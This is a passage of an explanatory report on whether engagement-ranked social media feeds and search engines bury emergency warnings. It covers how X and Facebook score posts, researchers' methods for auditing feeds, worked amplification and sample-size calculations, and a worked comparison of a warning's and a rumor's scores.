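# Do engagement-optimized feeds and search engines bury safety information in emergencies?

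## Emergency information, ranked feeds and what it means to bury a warning

Social media feeds and search engines choose which posts and pages a person sees, and in what order. During a fire, flood or epidemic, those posts and pages include evacuation orders and shelter addresses. Most large feeds use engagement-based ranking, in which software orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will like, reply to, share, click or keep watching them. A post can rank high on these measures without helping someone decide whether to leave the house.

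Carole Billingham lived near a Costco in Colorado. While a wildfire burned in the area, she learned from Facebook that people were evacuating the store, and she and her husband realized that they should leave too. Many residents in that fire learned more from one another on social media than from county systems and the news, according to the local magazine Yellow Scene (2023). This worked for Billingham only because Facebook showed her the news about the Costco while it was still useful, ahead of whatever else it could have shown her.

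### How a ranked feed works

Meta describes the basic steps in *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026. The software first gathers every post from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, except those Facebook has flagged for breaking its rules. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Other models then predict what the user will do with each post, such as scroll past it, open its link or watch its video. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score, sorts the posts by score, and adjusts the order so that the user doesn't get several videos in a row. In a longer account of the same feed, Meta adds that the system inserts recommended posts from strangers, and then ads, at the end of this process.

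X (2026) has published code for its own main feed, called For You, along with notes on how it runs. Candidates come from two places: accounts the user follows, and a search across everyone else's posts for things similar to what the user has engaged with before. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and muted accounts. A model then estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read and a report for abuse. The score is a weighted sum:

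score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, and the sizes of all these weights matter a good deal for a dry official notice. The highest-scoring posts go through, and a final filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts.

That sum has no term for whether a person is in the path of a fire. An evacuation order can still score well if people repost it or stop to read it, as many do in an emergency, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether warnings end up low in the feed. Facebook's formula also covers somewhat more than engagement, because Meta surveys users on whether posts were worth their time and uses the answers to make predictions about other posts.

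Ranked feeds are usually compared with chronological feeds, which show posts from followed accounts, newest first. A chronological feed is simple and has obvious appeal when conditions change by the minute, but it is getting harder to find. Social Media Today reported that since November 2025, X has ranked even its Following tab by predicted engagement unless the user switches it back. A PiunikaWeb reporter looked for the switch on an Android phone and couldn't find it (*X Following feed not in chronological order*, 2026). Facebook still offers a newest-first view behind a "Following" button. TikTok users couldn't sort their main feed by newest during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a central complaint in The Verge's *Social media platforms are not built for this*.

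A chronological feed can also cause people to miss warnings. Someone who doesn't follow the fire department will never see its posts there, while a ranked feed might show them anyway. If a user follows a few hundred accounts that post often, an hour-old evacuation order will be far down the feed.

Search differs from both because the user types in what they need. A feed's software relies only on past behavior, and a person who has never been near a wildfire has no history of looking for wildfire news. A search engine receives the words "Clearlake evacuation zone" and can match pages to them, though it can still rank a wrong or outdated page first.

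### Official guidance and its channels

Official guidance here means warnings and instructions from bodies responsible for public safety. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues tornado, flood and storm warnings, sheriffs and fire departments tell people to evacuate, and health agencies advise on outbreaks. These bodies push alerts to phones, brief radio and television stations, and post on their own websites. None of these channels ranks information by engagement. Social media is an additional channel, and each of the Weather Service's 122 local offices uses it to post forecasts, watches and warnings for its area, according to the National Weather Service's *Social Media* page.

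In a notice about its accounts on X, the National Weather Service calls them a supplemental service and warns that they "do not always reflect the most current information" on forecasts, watches and warnings. It doesn't guarantee how often the accounts will update. The agency calls X a powerful tool for spreading lifesaving information, but it tells followers not to rely on X as their primary source of alerts and sends them to its website and to NOAA Weather Radio, its broadcast network. This matters for judging feeds because a Weather Service post may be out of date before any software ranks it.

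Local officials give similar advice. Before Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, Mobile County's emergency manager urged residents to get storm updates from a trusted source like the Weather Service, not from social media (Duggins, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*, 2026). Residents may not follow this advice. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026), Gary Lackmann, an atmospheric scientist at North Carolina State University, said of the public that "they're just looking at what's in their feed."

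Emergency agencies have mostly accepted this and use the platforms their audience uses. Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025), in *Engage and Mobilize!*, surveyed emergency professionals in the US and Europe between March and September 2022, analyzed 153 responses, and then interviewed 11 people at greater length. Over 75% of respondents said their agency used social media daily or weekly, and more than 90% rated its value for getting out timely, accessible information as somewhat high or very high. A lack of staff or management support was the most critical barrier to using it in an emergency operations center for 36% of respondents, while 29% picked unverified information. Over 60% of the answers about job roles described people doing several jobs at once.

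In the interviews, agency staff said they still rely on television, radio and press releases. They complained that the public is spread across too many platforms to reach, and that people now choose platforms based on their political views. One county official described a graphic, irrelevant video that was the only reply to an official post for weeks. Agency policy barred staff from deleting the video, so they kept posting new messages, hoping to push it down people's feeds.

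The researchers recruited volunteers through professional mailing lists and LinkedIn. Of the responses, 47% came from the US and 36% from Portugal, so "Europe" here largely means Portugal. The survey closed before Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X. It's decent evidence of what emergency staff do and worry about, but it can't show what residents saw because the researchers didn't survey them.

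### Four ways to bury a warning

People who say that a feed buried a warning may mean any of several events, with different causes. The platform may have blocked, demoted or delayed the warning, or other posts may have outnumbered it.

Blocking means the platform removes the post or cuts off the account. On September 8, 2024, Lauri Hutchinson, a fire safety coordinator in Lake County, California, was posting evacuation updates on the fast-moving Boyles Fire when a retired sheriff's deputy asked why she had deleted them. Facebook had removed them as spam. The Washington Post reported this case in an investigation, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West* (2024), that found more than 40 such removals across at least 20 fires and one hurricane. Many of the people affected were volunteers passing on official links, but agencies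 lost posts too. During a fire near Leadville, Colorado, Facebook repeatedly deleted the US Forest Service's daily updates and suspended the page that carried them.

Blocking is the easiest of the four to prove, because a removal notice and a screenshot are enough. But 40 screenshots can't establish how often emergency posts were removed, since nobody outside Facebook knows how many stayed up. They also don't show whether optimizing for engagement played a part. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 796* attributes the removals to Facebook's moderation system, and a moderation system can wrongly remove posts even from an unranked feed.

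Demotion leaves the post up but places it lower than some baseline would. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) distinguishes between removing an item from the pool of candidates and flagging it so that a later stage ranks it lower. A post can also rank low without a flag because its predicted engagement is poor. If a county sheriff posts an evacuation order at 3:10, a resident who follows the sheriff might find it at the top of a chronological feed at 3:12 but fortieth in the ranked feed, under videos of the flames. That would be demotion relative to the chronological baseline. To establish it, someone has to record both feeds for the same user at about the same time, which researchers call a paired-feed audit. A view count or a user's account of one feed isn't enough. The Verge's writer scrolled through endless fire footage on TikTok while questions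 like "Should I evacuate?" went unanswered. The feed was useless to someone with those questions, but without a second feed for comparison, we can't tell whether TikTok demoted the answers or hardly anyone had posted them.

A delayed warning arrives after it has stopped being useful. On the evening of August 29, 2018, a Penn State television program posted on Facebook about damaging thunderstorms crossing western Pennsylvania. Some people didn't see the post until hours or days later, according to Penn State's *Trusted Weather Sources and Social "Media-rology"*, a course page that tells students to check timestamps. In a best practice statement, the American Meteorological Society cautions forecasters that a site's algorithm may put engagement over timeliness, so that users see time-sensitive posts after they expire.

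Proving that the feed caused a delay requires four timestamps, and most anecdotes have only two. Suppose an agency issues a warning at 6:00 and posts it at 6:12, and a resident opens the app at 6:15 but first sees the warning at 8:40. The agency took twelve minutes to post the warning, and the resident opened the app three minutes later. The feed may have caused the remaining two hours and twenty-five minutes of delay, provided that the resident was still scrolling. If the resident didn't open the app until 8:38, the feed could have caused at most two minutes of the delay. The Penn State example doesn't include the time when each person opened Facebook, so it shows that late viewing happens but doesn't establish the cause.

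These categories overlap in practice. When the Masonite Fire broke out near Ukiah, California, in September 2024, Facebook removed the first post by Danilla Sands, who runs a local emergency group with 37,000 members. Her second post stayed up, but 35 minutes had passed by then, so for her readers the block amounted to a delay.

Even a visible, prompt and well-placed warning can lose out to the sheer number of other posts. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a wave of viral AI-made videos announcing nonexistent severe weather, each aimed at one state. Emergency managers can't keep up with rumors at this speed, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). To show that other posts outnumbered a warning, a researcher needs counts for both, ideally of what people inside the danger zone saw. Worldwide totals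 are misleading because a celebrity's rumor collects views from people thousands of miles from the danger.

### Why view counts don't settle the cause

Public arguments most often rely on comparisons of reach, meaning the number of views a post or account receives for whatever reason. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used this evidence in a report summarized in MediaWell's *Extreme Weather*. The group cited the broadcaster Alex Jones, whose false claims about the Los Angeles fires drew many views on X, as an example of conspiracy theorists drowning out emergency response. Because reach counts views from every source, it doesn't show whether the algorithm was responsible for them.

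Amplification is the ratio of the views a post gets under ranking to the views it would have gotten under a baseline, such as a chronological feed. Almost every comparison of a rumor's views with a warning's leaves out the baseline. Suppose a rumor gets 800,000 views during a fire and the fire department's warning gets 10,000. If a chronological feed would have produced the same two numbers, ranking changed nothing, and the gap probably comes from one account having far more followers. If it would have produced 400,000 and 5,000, ranking doubled both. If it would have produced 200,000 and 20,000, ranking quadrupled the rumor's views and halved the warning's, which is the outcome people worry about. The observed counts are the same in all three cases, so they can't show on their own whether ranking buried the warning.

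A rumor can also spread further than official information because its author posts thirty times while an understaffed county office posts twice, or because people pass it on by hand, in group chats and from other sites. The Center's researchers also analyzed 100 viral posts on each of three major platforms. Because these posts had already gone viral, the sample can show how seldom platforms attached a fact-check to them, but not how often false posts go viral compared with true ones.

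None of this rules out ranking as a cause, because an account may have gained its huge following through years of favorable placement. In that case, even the chronological baseline reflects past amplification.

### True rumors and late warnings

Official posts can be wrong, and some rumors, which are unverified claims, turn out to be true. The University of Waterloo's *Social media pressures may boost costs of fighting wildfires* (2026) describes a study of California wildfires led by Garros Gong. Gong found that public posts with useful location details may speed up the response, while highly emotional posts with little information can distort where responders send resources.

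Official channels fail as well. While Sands's post was missing during the Masonite Fire, residents told her that the county's phone alerts, which were moving to a new app, weren't working well. In Clearlake, the fire and sheriff's departments were stretched too thin to post everything in real time, so volunteers listening to scanners often posted updates first. In January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation alert meant for one fire area to nearly 10 million people.

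This complicates grading a feed by counting official posts near the top. An auditor sorting Billingham's feed by source could have classified the news about the Costco as rumor and scored its prominence as a failure.

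## How auditors measure what a ranking system shows

An audit is a systematic test, usually run by outsiders, of what a ranking system shows. Auditors need to find out what a feed showed and to whom before they can judge it, which is hard because each user gets a different feed and most of it disappears when they refresh the page. Most of the audits described here ran in ordinary times or around elections, so researchers studying emergencies can use their methods but can't assume the same results.

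### View counts

An auditor without inside access can start by comparing view counts. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) used the counts that Twitter supplied to outside developers to compare tweets that had similar engagement and came from accounts with similar numbers of followers. Matching on followers accounts for the fact that larger accounts get more views. Matching on engagement is more doubtful, since a tweet gets likes partly because the ranking showed it to more people. If ranking doubles a rumor's views, and its likes double as a result, the auditor will match it with other heavily liked tweets and miss some of the amplification.

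*County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022), which used Twitter's own records, made a different adjustment, assuming that views rise in proportion to both an account's followers and its number of tweets. An account with 10,000 followers and four tweets should then get twenty times the views of one with 1,000 followers and two tweets. A county fire department whose views fell far short of the expected number would have reason to suspect the ranking system, although dull posts could also explain the shortfall.

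View counts can show that rumors got more views than an agency's warning, but they are only weak evidence that the ranking system demoted the warning. A final total doesn't show when the views occurred, so an auditor looking for delay would have to record the count every few minutes. Blocked posts have no view count, so the auditor will miss them without a separate list of everything the agency posted.

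### Sock puppets

A sock puppet is an account that researchers run to imitate a user and record what the system shows it. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 sock puppets on X for 24 days, starting on Election Day in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas using census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to choose, for each post, whether the account would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account made eight visits a day of about ten minutes each, four to the ranked For You feed and four to the chronological Following feed. The researchers recorded over 200,000 post views.

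Auditors who control the accounts can change one visible detail, such as birth date or apparent location, and keep the behavior the same. In a fire, an auditor could run two otherwise identical accounts, one apparently in the threatened county and one elsewhere, and see whether only the local account gets the evacuation order. But Morosini and colleagues set location through the internet address and couldn't confirm that X used it. They also moved accounts between states, a much larger scale than an evacuation zone, which may be a few streets wide.

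If a puppet follows the fire department and the auditor also records the department's own page, the auditor can detect all four kinds of burial. If a post disappears from the page, that suggests it was blocked or the agency deleted it. A post that is still there may appear low in the puppet's feed, appear late, or appear among hundreds of rumors. But puppets don't belong to the local groups where much fire news travels, so the fire news in their feeds may differ from what a resident sees.

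Search engines are easier to test this way. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, built automated browsers that searched eight engines. The browsers started a new search every seven minutes, exactly on the minute, and erased their cookies between searches. The researchers ran several identical machines at once because engines sometimes return different results to identical browsers. Without duplicates, an auditor can't tell whether two residents got different results because of location, search history or chance.

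### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok, mainly one from 2022 and one from 2024. The replication took about nine person-months. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other team's link was broken. TikTok's page layout changed several times during the work. The platform banned five of the researchers' bots during the audit and fifteen more afterward, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the audit couldn't run.

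Many of the results they did get differed from the originals. In the 2022 audit, following an account had the strongest effect on personalization, but in early 2025, watching a video for longer did. The feeds of two bots that behaved identically were only 10% similar, measured by shared hashtags, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit. The results also depended heavily on the measure used. Bots in different countries saw very different videos by a strict hashtag measure, but the difference was much smaller by a lenient one.

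It's hard to say how much of this came from changes at TikTok and how much from flaws in the original audits, some of which had bots watch the "interesting" videos for less time than the others. Either way, emergency researchers can't assume that a three-year-old finding about TikTok still holds. The 10% figure also means that researchers can infer very little from one puppet's feed during a flood about anyone else's, even someone with the same habits.

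### Two feeds for one user

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed, covering the screen so that the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Both sets were collected at the same moment and for the same follows, so differences between them came from the ranking system.

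This is the most direct test for demotion. It can also detect delay if the auditor saves the time of each post and captures the feeds repeatedly, and it can show how many rumors surrounded a warning. It can't detect blocking, because a post that the platform has removed is missing from both feeds. If the auditor captures only ten posts per feed, a warning in eleventh place looks the same as one in five-hundredth place. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) captured the first 100 posts of each feed instead.

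In their main experiment, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users in the US to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023, without X's involvement. This let them compare what people in each group later knew and did, which a snapshot of two feeds can't show. In a fire-prone county, researchers could use the same design to compare how soon each group learned of an evacuation order. They would again miss a blocked post, since neither group would see it.

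Twitter ran a much larger version when it introduced ranking in 2016, keeping a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared these users with a sample of users who had ranked feeds. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The two groups weren't fully separate, because users with chronological feeds still saw whatever their friends with ranked feeds retweeted. The researchers expected this to make the groups look more alike. The effect would probably be stronger in an emergency, because people who see an evacuation order share it widely.

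### Changing the order of a feed

Researchers can also change the order of posts themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Each volunteer installed an extension that intercepted the For You feed before it appeared and sent the posts to a server. A language model then identified political posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the server returned the feed in a new order. This process added about three seconds to the first load.

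A study published in *Science* in 2025 used a browser extension to alter volunteers' X feeds. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts down for some volunteers and inserting extra ones for others, while control groups kept the feed X had given them. Moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, and those volunteers ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale. Volunteers who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Across all groups, 74% reported that they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, called the method "tremendously astute" in comments to Science Media Centre Spain.

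This design measures how a different order of posts would affect people. It uses X's own order as the control, so it doesn't measure whether X buries anything. The extension also couldn't access posts that X had never sent to the browser, so the researchers had to take the hostile posts they inserted from other volunteers' feeds.

That limit is manageable in emergencies because an extension could insert current warnings from the county's website. The researchers also placed short surveys among the posts, and a study during a fire could use these to ask, "Is your address under an evacuation order?" But no ethics board should let anyone move warnings down the feed during a fire, so researchers could use only the half of the experiment that moves them up.

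### Donated histories and company records

In Europe, users can demand a copy of the data a platform holds on them and donate it to researchers. This data comes from real residents' phones, and researchers can collect it after the emergency is over. It is useful for studying delay. For example, it may show that a resident watched a video about a road closure at 8:40 when the agency had posted it at 6:12, and it can show how many rumors the resident watched in between. Donated data doesn't include a second feed for comparison, so it can't establish that the platform demoted the video.

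The data TikTok provides on request can also be incomplete. Mosnar and colleagues requested the data on their own bots and found that the viewing history matched their logs almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same gap appeared for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website. Those likes and follows may never have reached the ranking system, which weakens any conclusion about their effect.

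Only the company can look for all four kinds of burial on a large scale. Its records can include the removed posts, the scores, the position of each post and the time each person saw it. They would also show how many emergency posts stayed up, the number missing from the investigation of Facebook's wildfire removals. But the company decides which questions to answer. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 published audits of online platforms and found that the platforms themselves had led only three, at Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn.

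Their review also shows where auditors have looked. A hundred of the audits covered the United States, while Germany came next with 24. The Philippines and Indonesia, where typhoons, floods or earthquakes are common, were each covered by name in one audit. 75% of the audits explicitly focused on English, and none focused on Hindi. Google Search was the subject of 67 audits, compared with 13 for Facebook and 5 for TikTok. Urman and colleagues point out that the same software would produce different feeds in another country because it would have different posts to choose from. This literature offers almost no evidence on whether Facebook buries Tagalog typhoon warnings for people in Manila.

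### Calculating amplification

Auditors who have a ranked feed and a baseline can calculate amplification, a measure that Huszár and colleagues introduced for users assigned to different feeds. Morosini and colleagues adapted it for accounts that browse both:

amplification = (share of items in the ranked feed ÷ share of items in the baseline − 1) × 100%

Suppose 1,000 residents each look at 100 posts in a ranked feed and 100 in a chronological one. Official posts make up 4% of the ranked feeds and 5% of the chronological feeds. Dividing 4 by 5 gives 0.8, so amplification is −20%, meaning that ranking has cut the share of official posts by a fifth.

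Whether that drop is bad depends on who saw the official posts. The 5% could consist of 500 residents who follow the sheriff and see ten updates each, while the other 500 see none. The 4% could consist of 800 residents who see five updates each. If we count the people who saw at least one official post, as Huszár and colleagues did with politicians' tweets, ranking increased the number from 500 to 800, so amplification is +60%. For a warning, I trust the count of people over the count of posts, because a family needs to see an evacuation order only once.

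The ranked feed also contains posts from strangers, so, as Morosini and colleagues note, their ratio measures the whole change from switching feeds, not just the effect of ordering. Official posts could lose share simply because the ranked feed adds hundreds of videos from elsewhere. On a quiet day the baseline may contain no official posts, so the ratio can't be calculated. For daily figures, the researchers instead subtracted one share from the other, which in the example gives a loss of one percentage point.

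### Choosing a baseline

A chronological feed favors accounts that post often, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Suppose someone follows a sheriff who posts twice in an hour, a volunteer who posts eight times and a television station that posts forty times. In their chronological feed for that hour, 4% of the posts would come from the sheriff and 80% from the station. If a ranked feed showed two posts from each account, the sheriff's share would rise to a third, and an auditor comparing the two feeds would report that ranking amplified official guidance about eightfold.

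*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) builds this advantage for frequent posters into a model of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In the simulated chronological feed, an account's visibility is proportional to how much it posts. When the researchers fitted the model to real data from the ranked feed, visibility still grew with posting, but less than proportionally. So a county office could increase its visibility in the chronological baseline, and appear more demoted by ranking, by posting the same message repeatedly.

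The baseline also reflects past ranking, and X's Following tab is no longer chronological by default.

Auditors can also use baselines other than a chronological feed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared left- and right-leaning sock puppets on X with politically balanced ones. A similar audit during a fire could compare accounts inside and outside the county. This would show whether the feed responds to location, but it wouldn't detect a feed that buried warnings for everyone. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that users said they most wanted to see. After a fire, residents could likewise choose the posts they would most have wanted to see, although by then they'd know which warnings had turned out to matter.

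### What a lower rank costs

Demotion matters only if people pay less attention to lower posts. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 585 Reddit users. Each participant saw a screenshot of ten popular posts and had two minutes to choose one to three to read further. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post at different ranks. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%.

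Participants hardly noticed this. Only 27 of the 585 named position as a reason for their choices, while 550 named the content. Rank had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or relevant they found a post, which suggests that fewer people read a demoted warning, but those who do find it just as credible.

Participants who had declared an interest in a topic had about 40% higher odds of choosing a post on it. They were browsing for something interesting, so the figure probably doesn't apply directly to someone facing a fire. A frightened resident may look harder for the word "evacuation." But participants saw all ten posts in a single screenshot, and a resident may never scroll down to a warning ranked fortieth.

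### What emergencies add

Emergencies can develop too quickly for these audit methods to capture. Piccardi and colleagues spent three days just measuring normal behavior, but a wildfire can force a town to evacuate in an afternoon. Morosini and colleagues scheduled eight visits a day, which still leaves an average of three hours between visits, long enough for an evacuation order to be issued and expire without the audit recording it.

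Local emergencies also affect few people. A county of 70,000 holds about one in 4,800 US residents, so a national sample of 1,256 people would have about a one-in-four chance of including anyone from that county. Many residents will also be reading on phones in their cars. The X experiment worked only in desktop browsers, which was a major reason why only 1,753 of the 4,293 people who started the screening on one recruitment site got the extension running.

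Auditors can also have trouble placing sock puppets in the right location. Mosnar and colleagues found that some of the internet connections they rented weren't in the country the seller had listed. An auditor who needs a connection in a particular evacuation zone would probably find the listed locations even less reliable.

Safety information can become false during an emergency. "Zone 4 can stay" may be official guidance at 3:10 and false at 3:40. If a feed shows a post repeating it at 4:00, an auditor who labels posts by source will wrongly count it as a success. The labels need a time and a place, so someone has to save every official order with the minute it took effect and the minute it lapsed.

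Finally, a platform may change its ranking during a study, as Meta did while academics were studying its feeds around the 2020 US election. Gauthier and colleagues warn that companies can do this without researchers knowing. User behavior can change too. The model of Italian Twitter outperformed the assumption that each month would repeat the last, except in March 2020, when Covid-19 broke out in Italy. That's one month in one country, but it's a good reason not to estimate what people see in a disaster from what they see in an ordinary week.

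### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a fall in official posts from 5% of a feed to 4%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If every post were independent, the number needed in each arm (one arm being the ranked feed and the other the baseline) would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700 posts

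But posts in one person's feed aren't independent. Someone who follows three fire agencies will see far more official posts than someone who follows none. If posts within a feed have a modest correlation of 0.05 and each user supplies 100 posts, the auditor has to multiply the required number of posts by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, which brings it to about 40,000 posts, or 400 users, per arm.

| Fall in official posts | Posts recorded per user | Users needed per arm |
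|---|---|---|
| 5% to 4% | 10 | about 980 |
| 5% to 4% | 100 | about 400 |
| 5% to 4% | 1,000 | about 340 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 100 | about 54 |

Large cuts are much easier to detect than small ones. Recording ten times as many posts from each person barely helps, so money is better spent on recruiting more people. A paired-feed audit uses the same people for both arms, so it would need only 400 people in total, and often fewer because each person serves as their own comparison.

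The same arithmetic applies to puppet accounts, because accounts with the same persona behave alike. The 200,000 post views on X came from 14 personas, so Morosini and colleagues treated the persona as the unit when they calculated their uncertainty.

### An audit prepared before the season

Researchers can't recruit 400 residents while a fire is spreading, so they have to start months earlier. In winter, a team could choose twenty fire-prone counties and recruit 60 volunteers in the highest-risk parts of each. The total of 1,200 would be close to the size of the X re-ranking experiment. Volunteers would install an extension that saves the first 100 posts of both feeds once a week. They would also agree to donate their phone histories after a fire, where the platform allows it.

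The weekly captures would show what each feed looks like in ordinary times and how strongly posts within a feed actually correlate. The team would use them to revise its sample size, similarly to how Piccardi and colleagues used a pilot of 70 people.

Alongside the volunteers, the team would run identical pairs of sock puppet accounts, some following the local agencies and some not, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance. Automated browsers, set up like those of Ulloa and colleagues, would search for "evacuation" and the town's name on a fixed schedule. Another program would archive every order from the county's website and alert system, with its time and zone. Someone would have to be on call to repair these tools whenever a platform changed its pages. The team would also need legal advice, since bots often break a platform's terms. Mosnar and colleagues argue that the EU's Digital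 Services Act permits the use of bots for research into systemic risks, but the Act would not cover a study in California.

When the county issues a warning, the system would switch to capturing volunteers' feeds every ten minutes while they are open, so volunteers who are evacuating would not have to do anything. It would do the same in a similar county with no fire. If official posts rose in both counties' feeds at the same time, the platform probably changed its ranking everywhere. A rise only in the county with the fire would be harder to interpret, because the platform might have boosted local agencies or residents might have started clicking on their posts more.

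The team should publish its main measure in advance. A sensible one is the share of volunteers, for each of the two feeds, who saw a current order for their zone within ten minutes of opening the app. Position, delay and the number of contradicting rumors would be secondary measures.

With 60 volunteers, the team could detect from one fire that ranking had halved the share of official posts, but not that it had cut the share by a fifth. Detecting the smaller cut would take at least seven such fires, and probably more, because people in the same fire see many of the same posts. If no fire came, the team would still have a season of paired feeds from twenty counties and volunteers in place for a later fire.

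## How a feed scores and times an official warning

An audit can show that a warning ranked low, but explaining why requires the numbers behind its score. A feed starts with the weighted sum of predicted reactions and may then adjust it for the post's age, its author and the variety of posts around it. The predictions differ by user, so the same evacuation order can rank first for one resident and fortieth for a neighbor. X is the easiest feed to illustrate with numbers because it has published its weights, though other feeds may weight the same reactions quite differently.

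### Published weights, 2023 to 2026

Twitter, as X was then called, released a set of weights in 2023. Social Media Today reported that a like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, while a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75. Watching at least half of a video counted 0.005. landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists negative weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool built on these weights, the live system may have used other values even then.

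A different list spread more widely at the time, but CSMaP, a social media research center at New York University, traced its figures to the code for search and for gathering candidate posts, not to the formula that ranked the feed. The list included a 30-fold boost for likes, a two- to fourfold boost for paid accounts, a twofold boost for images and a penalty for posts containing only a link.

In January 2026, X replaced its hand-built features with a model based on the AI system Grok, PPC Land (2026) reported. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that outsiders could once read some of the system's preferences directly in the code, but those preferences are now in the trained model. X added the weights to the public code in August, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

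| Predicted reaction | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" or similar | −74 | −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The August figures come from Business Insider's reading of the code, which Social Media Today summarized, and they have already changed. The X user Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 4 a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps.

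Two changes to Twitter's ranking since 2023 matter most for warnings. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and by August 2026 it counted ten times as much. Viewing time now counts too, adding 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code. The Knight First Amendment Institute had praised Twitter in 2023 for apparently leaving out predictions of viewing time, because people can't help staring at some posts that they would never choose to share. Footage of a burning street would be one example.

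The formula multiplies these weights by predicted reactions, not by counts of past ones, so it's wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude, as many users did, that one report cancels 468 likes. If conspiracy theorists report a fire department's post in large numbers, the formula doesn't subtract 234 points for each report, but the reports could still hurt the post in other ways, such as through moderation or the model's next round of training.

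### A warning and a rumor in numbers

Suppose a county posts an evacuation notice while another account posts a rumor that arsonists started the fire. The probabilities in this example are invented. For a typical user, the model predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a repost for both posts. It predicts a 0.2% chance of a reply to the notice and a 2% chance of a reply to the rumor. With the 2023 weights:

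notice = 0.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.047

rumor = 0.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.29

The rumor scores about six times as high as the warning, entirely because of replies. With the August 2026 weights, it scores four times as high (0.12 versus 0.03).

Negative feedback narrows the gap if users give it mainly to the rumor. If the model also predicts a 0.3% chance that the user will mark the rumor "not interested," the 2023 weight of −74 lowers the rumor's score by 0.222, to 0.068, which is less than one and a half times the notice's score. At a 0.33% chance, the two scores are about equal.

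But the notice has a lower score, so a chance of about 1 in 1,600 that the user will mark it "not interested" is enough to cancel it. People two counties away may well do that after their sixth notice about a fire that doesn't threaten them. Because the model predicts each user's reactions separately, this should lower the notice mostly in those people's feeds, if the model can distinguish them from residents of the evacuation zone. In the August code, a post whose negative predictions outweigh its positive ones drops below every other post.

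X could close the gap by multiplying the notice's score by about 6.2 under the 2023 weights, or by 4 under the August 2026 weights. Readers could also close it by sharing the notice. Under the 2023 weights, the chance of a repost would have to rise from 1% to about 25%, which is hard to imagine for any post. Under the 2026 weights, a 0.45% chance that the user will copy the link is enough, so a warning that people paste into group chats is much more likely to close the gap.

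A gap like this matters more when more high-scoring posts are competing. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request, keeps the 50 with the highest scores and shows 35. A notice with a quarter of the rumor's score may still be shown on a quiet day, but it may not appear at all when many people are posting about the fire.

### Why replies are a poor guide

The example depends on rumors attracting more replies than notices. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, described a similar pattern in August 2026. He said the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies led the system to show more of the same (404 Media, 2026).

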